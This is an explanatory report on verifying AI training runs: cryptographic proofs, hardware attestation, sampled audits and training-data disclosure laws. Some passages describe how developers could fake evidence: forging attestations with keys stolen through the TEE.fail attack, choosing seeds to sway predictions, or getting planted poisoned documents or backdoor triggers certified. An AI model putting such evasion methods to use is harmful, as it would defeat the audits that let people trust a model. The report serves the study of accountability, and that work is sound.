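Their slowest step for that model covered 2,048 tokens and took 253 seconds. A training batch for the smaller Olmo 3 model has 2,048 times as many tokens, so at that rate a single GPU would take six days per batch and about 23,000 years for the whole run. The proof would still cover only LoRA updates, while pretraining changes every weight.

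### Why rounding gets in the way

Proof systems do arithmetic in a finite field, typically the whole numbers below a large prime, where results are exact and the order of additions doesn't matter. GPUs, however, round intermediate results. In the matrix example, rounding would make A(B*r*) and C*r* differ slightly even for an honest developer, and a test that tolerates small differences could let a dishonest developer pass with a slightly wrong C.

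Existing systems avoid this by converting every number to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 0.25 × 0.5 becomes 250 × 500 = 125,000, which the prover then divides by 1,000 to get 125. The prover has to prove each of these rescalings too. The proof covers a whole-number version of the training, whose weights would differ from those the GPUs produced.

A developer could train in whole numbers from the start and release the resulting model. Xia and colleagues suggest designing number formats that suit both GPUs and proofs, but they consider it an open question whether training in them would be accurate enough.

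### Sampling a frontier-scale run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a method that keeps the GPUs' own arithmetic and does not try to prove everything. The paper starts from an earlier estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would bring the cost for the larger Olmo 3 model to roughly $1.4 trillion.

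In one design, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of one training step before the run begins. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines to provide independent evidence that the computation took place. Once all these hashes are fixed, an auditor picks steps and individual values at random. The developer repeats the chosen steps and proves that the chosen values are correct, including their rounding.

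If 1% of the values in a matrix are false, a sample of 4,605 values has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing them all. If only one value in a million is false, a sample of that size has less than a 0.5% chance of including a false one. As with random replays, any step the auditor doesn't pick goes unchecked.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of that comes from making the GPUs give identical results every time, a figure based on a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Larger runs often split single matrices across several GPUs, and existing ways of making that repeatable reduce the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64–89%. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

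Nobody has built the system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version to take about three years. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, was done correctly, which they say nobody has done for a network with a million weights or more. That is hard to reconcile with Kaizen's proof for a network with 10 million weights, unless they mean a proof in the GPU's own arithmetic.

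Sampling can also have little benefit if the model is small. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes VeriML, which proves only randomly chosen parts of training. For a classifier of handwritten digits, checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, only 0.3 seconds less than running the calculation itself.

### Proving only where the data came from

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, skip the training steps to save time, and report proofs that take less than a second. An authority such as a hospital signs a record that contains a commitment to its dataset. The model's provider fine-tunes on the dataset and computes ΔW, the difference between the new weights and the old. For each layer *j*, the provider then multiplies this difference by a list of random-looking numbers *v* derived from the commitments to the signed record, and adds up the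 results:

Bⱼ = Σ ΔWⱼ[k] · vⱼ[k]

The provider proves that the signature is valid, that the sums are correct, and that ΔW is the difference between the two models. Another proof links the record to a particular question and answer.

The steps Namazi and colleagues describe don't seem to support their claim that this guarantees the model was exposed to the dataset. None of the proofs depends on how training on the documents changed the weights. A provider could obtain the signed record, train on different data, compute ΔW from the result and pass every check. For a published corpus, the scheme would add little assurance beyond a signed statement from the developer.

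### One attested run, step by step

Hardware attestation relies on trust in hardware instead of a mathematical proof. Aguirre and Millet describe AICert, a 2024 prototype that uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. The prototype comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and Mithril Security, a start-up that works on secure hardware.

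A TPM has registers that software can add to but can't overwrite until the machine restarts. To record a new hash *m*, the chip joins it to the register's current value and hashes the result:

new value = H(old value ∘ m)

The final value therefore depends on everything recorded and on the order. A run goes as follows:

1. The machine starts up. Each piece of software, from the firmware to the operating system, goes into the registers as a hash before it runs.
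2. The training software records the hashes of the code, the settings and the data.
3. The model trains on ordinary GPUs.
4. The software records the hash of the finished weights.
5. The TPM signs the register values, and the software puts them in a certificate with the list of hashes.

An outsider checks the signature, recomputes the register values from the list, and compares the hashes with those of the published code, corpus and weights. This takes little longer than hashing the files.

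AICert works only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with data publicly available online. No third party had audited it when Aguirre and Millet wrote about it. They state that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but also that the project hasn't addressed poisoned datasets, so the certificate supports only a claim about which data the run used.

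A TPM also records only what a machine loaded. Someone who broke into the running system could therefore change the weights in memory before the software hashed them, and the certificate would look normal.

### Secure enclaves and confidential GPUs

A secure enclave protects a running program, even from the machine's owner, and can sign a statement identifying that program. Enclaves first appeared in ordinary processors, and NVIDIA has offered a similar confidential mode on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. Aguirre and Millet planned to support Azure's confidential GPUs next.

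Training entirely inside a processor's enclave is slow. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, fine-tuned a small image model this way, which took 211 seconds instead of 7. Large language models didn't fit in the enclave's memory. Confidential GPUs should avoid most of that slowdown because the arithmetic stays on the GPU, but they have to encrypt what they send to other chips. A run on a thousand GPUs may therefore slow down more than tests on one GPU suggest.

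Jin and colleagues use enclaves only for spot checks. Their system, AFTUNE, trains on ordinary GPUs and records hashes at the edges of blocks, each covering a few layers for a few training steps. An enclave later recomputes the blocks the customer picks. AFTUNE made fine-tuning 11–36% slower for language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. If 10% of 1,000 blocks were false, checking ten blocks at random would give about a 65% chance of finding a false one.

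Storage would be a problem for pretraining. AFTUNE kept 131 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Even at 131 GB, the 724 million sequences in the Olmo 3 mix would need about 46,000 TB.

AFTUNE's security analysis leaves out attacks on the enclave. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and showed that such keys could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. With a stolen key, a developer could sign a certificate for a training run that never happened. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is a serious concern when the developer owns the machines. Renting them from a cloud company makes forgery harder, as long as that company is honest.

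### What each method would catch

| | Proof of every step | Sampled proofs, as proposed for frontier runs | Hardware attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the verifier must trust | Nobody, if the cryptography and proof software are sound | Whoever runs the network devices | The chip maker and whoever has physical access |
| Cost to the developer | Thousands of times the training | 2–10% extra (estimate) | Little with a TPM, more with enclaves |
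| Data secretly added during the run | Caught | Caught if the auditor picks an affected step | Caught if the code can read only the named data |
| Weights edited after the run | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The proof or certificate identifies the exact weights, without the tolerance that replay needs, so later edits are easy to detect. But harmless changes, such as saving the weights in another number format, also break the match. For a model averaged from several branches, like the larger Olmo 3, the developer would have to provide evidence for each branch and for the averaging.

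Secret additions are harder to catch with attestation. A certificate can list the right corpus even if the training code also downloads another file halfway through, so someone has to read the hashed code. The software should also hash the files as the run reads them. In Marin's case, hashing the corrected dataset at its source would have produced a certificate for data that the run didn't use.

Both methods also depend on the starting weights. For pretraining, as with replay, these weights should come from a seed that the developer couldn't freely choose, or they might already reflect training on secret data. For fine-tuning, as in AICert and zkLoRA, the evidence doesn't cover where the base model came from.

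Even when the starting weights are genuinely random, a developer can change a model's predictions by choosing the seed. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, trained simple classifiers with 1,000 different seeds and found that a developer choosing among them could reverse up to 13.4% of the confident predictions. Each run would have had a valid proof, and the developer would not have to reveal the others. Deriving the seed from the corpus limits this freedom to choose, and if the corpus is public, anyone can check the seed without a further proof.

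### Models that already exist

A security chip can't sign a record of a training run that took place without it. Repeating the run on an attested machine would produce a certificate for the new weights, which would almost certainly differ from the released ones because of rounding.

To prove a training step cryptographically, the developer needs the values computed during it, and nobody keeps those for a whole pretraining run. Repeating the run recovers them only if it reproduces every step bit for bit. A proof in whole-number arithmetic would also fail because whole-number training on the same corpus wouldn't have produced exactly the released weights.

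Some simple models are an exception. In logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, each dataset has a single best set of weights *w*\*. Tan and colleagues prove that a model is close to it, without referring to how anyone trained the model:

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

The numerator is the size of the gradient at the model's weights, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A small gradient therefore means the weights are near the best ones for that dataset, so a developer could produce this proof years later. Language models have no single best set of weights.

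### Valid proofs of poisoned training

If a stranger planted documents in the corpus before the developer committed to it, the proof or certificate will simply confirm that the model was trained on them. A method from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let the developer also prove, using a random sample, that a public classifier flags only a small share of the data. But a sample of a million documents from several billion would probably include none of 250 planted ones, and the classifier might not recognise them even if it did.

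Proofs could still help when the training data stays secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can later ask for any calculation on that data, and the developer proves that the answer is correct. If someone discovered a backdoor's trigger, an auditor could ask how many training documents contain it.

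## What developers publish and what the law requires

Almost every check described so far needs something from the developer, such as the corpus, its hashes, the training order or the checkpoints. Most developers who release weights publish little of this, and no current rule requires them to publish enough for a thorough check.

### What 41 releases disclose

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audits the pretraining documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families, counting variants that share documentation as one release. It uses 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard. Seven criteria cover how the developer got the data, three cover how the developer processed it, and five cover the corpus, such as its size. The other nine cover computing power, training methods, whether the model derives from another model, and overlap between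 training data and tests.

GPT-5.6 extracted the evidence and proposed the scores, and both authors then checked every score. The second checker worked from the first one's records, so the study doesn't measure how often two independent readers would agree. A developer can also score zero despite partial disclosure. Meta gives the training compute for Llama 3.1 but gets no credit for it, because it doesn't explain how it measured the figure.

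The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, while the 14 releases that Islam and Zaman class as open-source or reproducible averaged 16.07. Part of this gap results from how the models were grouped, because access to data and code counted towards both a model's group and its score. About a third of the gap comes from four criteria on user data and licensed data, where developers can earn credit by stating that they used none.

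Only a few of the criteria bear on verification:

- *Data replicability* requires a list of all the training data that outsiders can get, free or from third parties, and where to get them. All 14 open-source releases met this and no open-weight release did.
- *Code access* split the same way. But the released code doesn't have to match the code the developer used, so a point here doesn't mean that an outsider can repeat a training step.
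- *Model dependencies* asks whether the model was built from another one, which a checker needs to know because the starting weights may already reflect other data. Only 17 releases met it.
- *External data access* requires a named, financially independent body with direct access to the data. None of the 41 met it, not even Olmo 3, whose training mix anyone can download.

None of the 24 criteria covers hashes, data order or checkpoints, so a developer could get full marks without publishing any of them.

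Newer releases often disclose less than their predecessors. Across 24 pairs of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta listed seven sources for Llama 1 with the share of each, from Common Crawl at 67% to Stack Exchange at 2%, but gave no such breakdown for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1.

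OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained three points and lost three others, including the one for model dependencies. Ai2 did not necessarily withdraw anything, because Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only if the developer had stated that it still applied. They recommend that every release say whether it does. Without such a statement, someone checking a model may test it against its predecessor's corpus.

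### What an outsider can get for each model

The table combines the audit's results with the evidence from earlier sections. "Sources listed" means the developer met the data replicability criterion, a weaker standard than offering the finished corpus for download. "Unconfirmed" marks items the audit did not cover, which the developer may or may not publish.

| Model | Corpus downloadable | Content hashes | Data order | Intermediate checkpoints | Training code | Independent check |
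| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia (2023) | Token files released, but the original host withdrew some of the text | Unconfirmed | Yes | 154 per model | Yes | Order test matched several models and exposed one wrong label |
| Amber (2023) | Yes | Unconfirmed | By chunk | One per chunk, without optimiser state | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Olmo 3 | Yes, as reconstructed mixes | Probably, for shards on Hugging Face | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed, though OLMo 2 passed the order test |
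| Marin 32B | Sources listed | Unconfirmed | Shuffling method described, full record unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Apertus | Sources listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| K2 V2 | Sources listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No full list of sources | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed |
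| Qwen 3 | No full list of sources | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed |
| Ministral 3 | No full list of sources | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed |

Pythia, which is more than three years old, has the fullest confirmed record. Outsiders used that record to discover a mislabelled model.

### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content of every new general-purpose model they put on the EU market, including open-source ones. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for the summary.

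The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Olmo 3 mix would fall in the middle range, and so would a corpus several thousand times smaller. The developer must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. It must also list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. For data licensed from copyright owners, it only has to state that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or something else. The form doesn't require the mixing proportions or hashes.

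Compliance was slow at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries in January 2026, including one that Microsoft had not labelled as such. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

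The summaries are often vague. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had named the websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Apertus gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. The lab bases its grades on the summary itself, so a clear and complete summary could get an A even if it were false.

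The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked about copyright. The Commission does not seem to have fined any company over a summary so far.

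A false summary would be hard to detect. The European Commission says the AI Office may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but will not check whether specific content was used in training. If the weights are public and the developer names an exact dataset, outsiders can run the membership tests described earlier, provided they can find comparable text that was not used to train the model. It is harder to prove that a developer used an undeclared source. A website's owner may see from server logs that a company's crawler copied the whole site, but the company may have discarded the text before training, and the summary doesn't have to list most domains.

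The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they trained on content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary and the owner would have to trust the answer. The AI Office also has a tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee or a lawsuit seems more likely to expose a false summary than anything in the summary.

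### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with this law without describing individual datasets, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). On intellectual property, OpenAI disclosed only that its datasets include public-domain data and data that may be protected by copyright. That is true of almost any large collection of web text, so no test of the model could show it to be false. A developer could disclose something checkable, such as a dataset's name and version, but the law does not require it.

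xAI sued in December 2025 to stop the law, making claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it on 4 March 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported. Loring (2026) points out that the judge did not rule the law constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and California replied in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). That summer, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in the year.

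Lawfare expects the appeal to influence how courts judge other AI transparency rules. A stricter law requiring developers to disclose hashes or training order would probably face similar objections.

### "Data information" in the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source AI Definition is a voluntary standard that the Open Source Initiative published in 2024. Islam and Zaman were still consulting version 1.0 in October 2026. The definition requires developers to provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not to release the training data itself. This information includes lists of all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and where to get it. Developers need only describe the data they can't share.

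An outsider has a better chance of catching a false statement under the definition than under either law, because they can obtain the listed data and test the weights against it. But the definition doesn't require hashes, so their copy may differ from the developer's. It also doesn't require a record of the training order, so outsiders can't run the order test. Nobody can test the weights against data that the developer only describes, and secret additions to the training data would be no easier to find.

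Building an equivalent system wouldn't show whether the released weights came from the published training data. Even a faithful rebuild ends with different weights, as the DataDecide replication found, and a developer could have produced a similar model with a different recipe.

### Why developers withhold data

xAI's main argument is competition. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company told the court that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for material it took from other people. Both have a point. Filtering and mixing take a lot of work, as the Olmo 3 team's did, and a rival could copy the results. But the names of well-known public datasets give away much less than the exact mix, which neither law requires.

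Copyright and privacy are the usual reasons for withholding the data itself, as with LAION's images and RefinedGAW's full text.

Commercial developers have another motive for disclosing little. The EU summary is meant to help copyright owners enforce their rights, so a candid one could help someone sue the company that wrote it. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

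### Hashes without texts, and access for auditors

A developer could publish a hash of every document and keep the texts private. Anyone who already had a document could then check whether it was on the list. But most training text comes from public web pages, so a competitor could download Common Crawl, extract the text in the same way, hash every page and see which ones the developer had kept. A plain list of hashes would reveal most of what the developer wanted to protect.

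The Merkle tree that Meiklejohn and colleagues propose for secret corpora avoids this, because outsiders learn only about the documents they ask about. But competitors could learn about the filters by asking about millions of pages, so the developer would have to limit requests, perhaps to people who own the text. Showing that the model was trained on that corpus would still require other evidence.

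An auditor could supply some of that evidence without seeing the whole corpus. Before training, the developer would log the root of a Merkle tree built over short pieces of the corpus in training order. Afterwards, the auditor would pick a million 64-token pieces at random, check that they belong to the tree, and run the order test on them. A sample of that size gave a clear result for OLMo 2 7B and would be about 0.001% of a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix. The auditor would also need the weights or the model's token probabilities. Passing the test would not rule out additional training data.

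The AI Office could take on this role for models sold in the EU. It can already demand information and access to a model for evaluations, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). But the Commission has ruled out checking summaries for specific content, and it is unclear whether a statistical test of a whole corpus would count as such a check.
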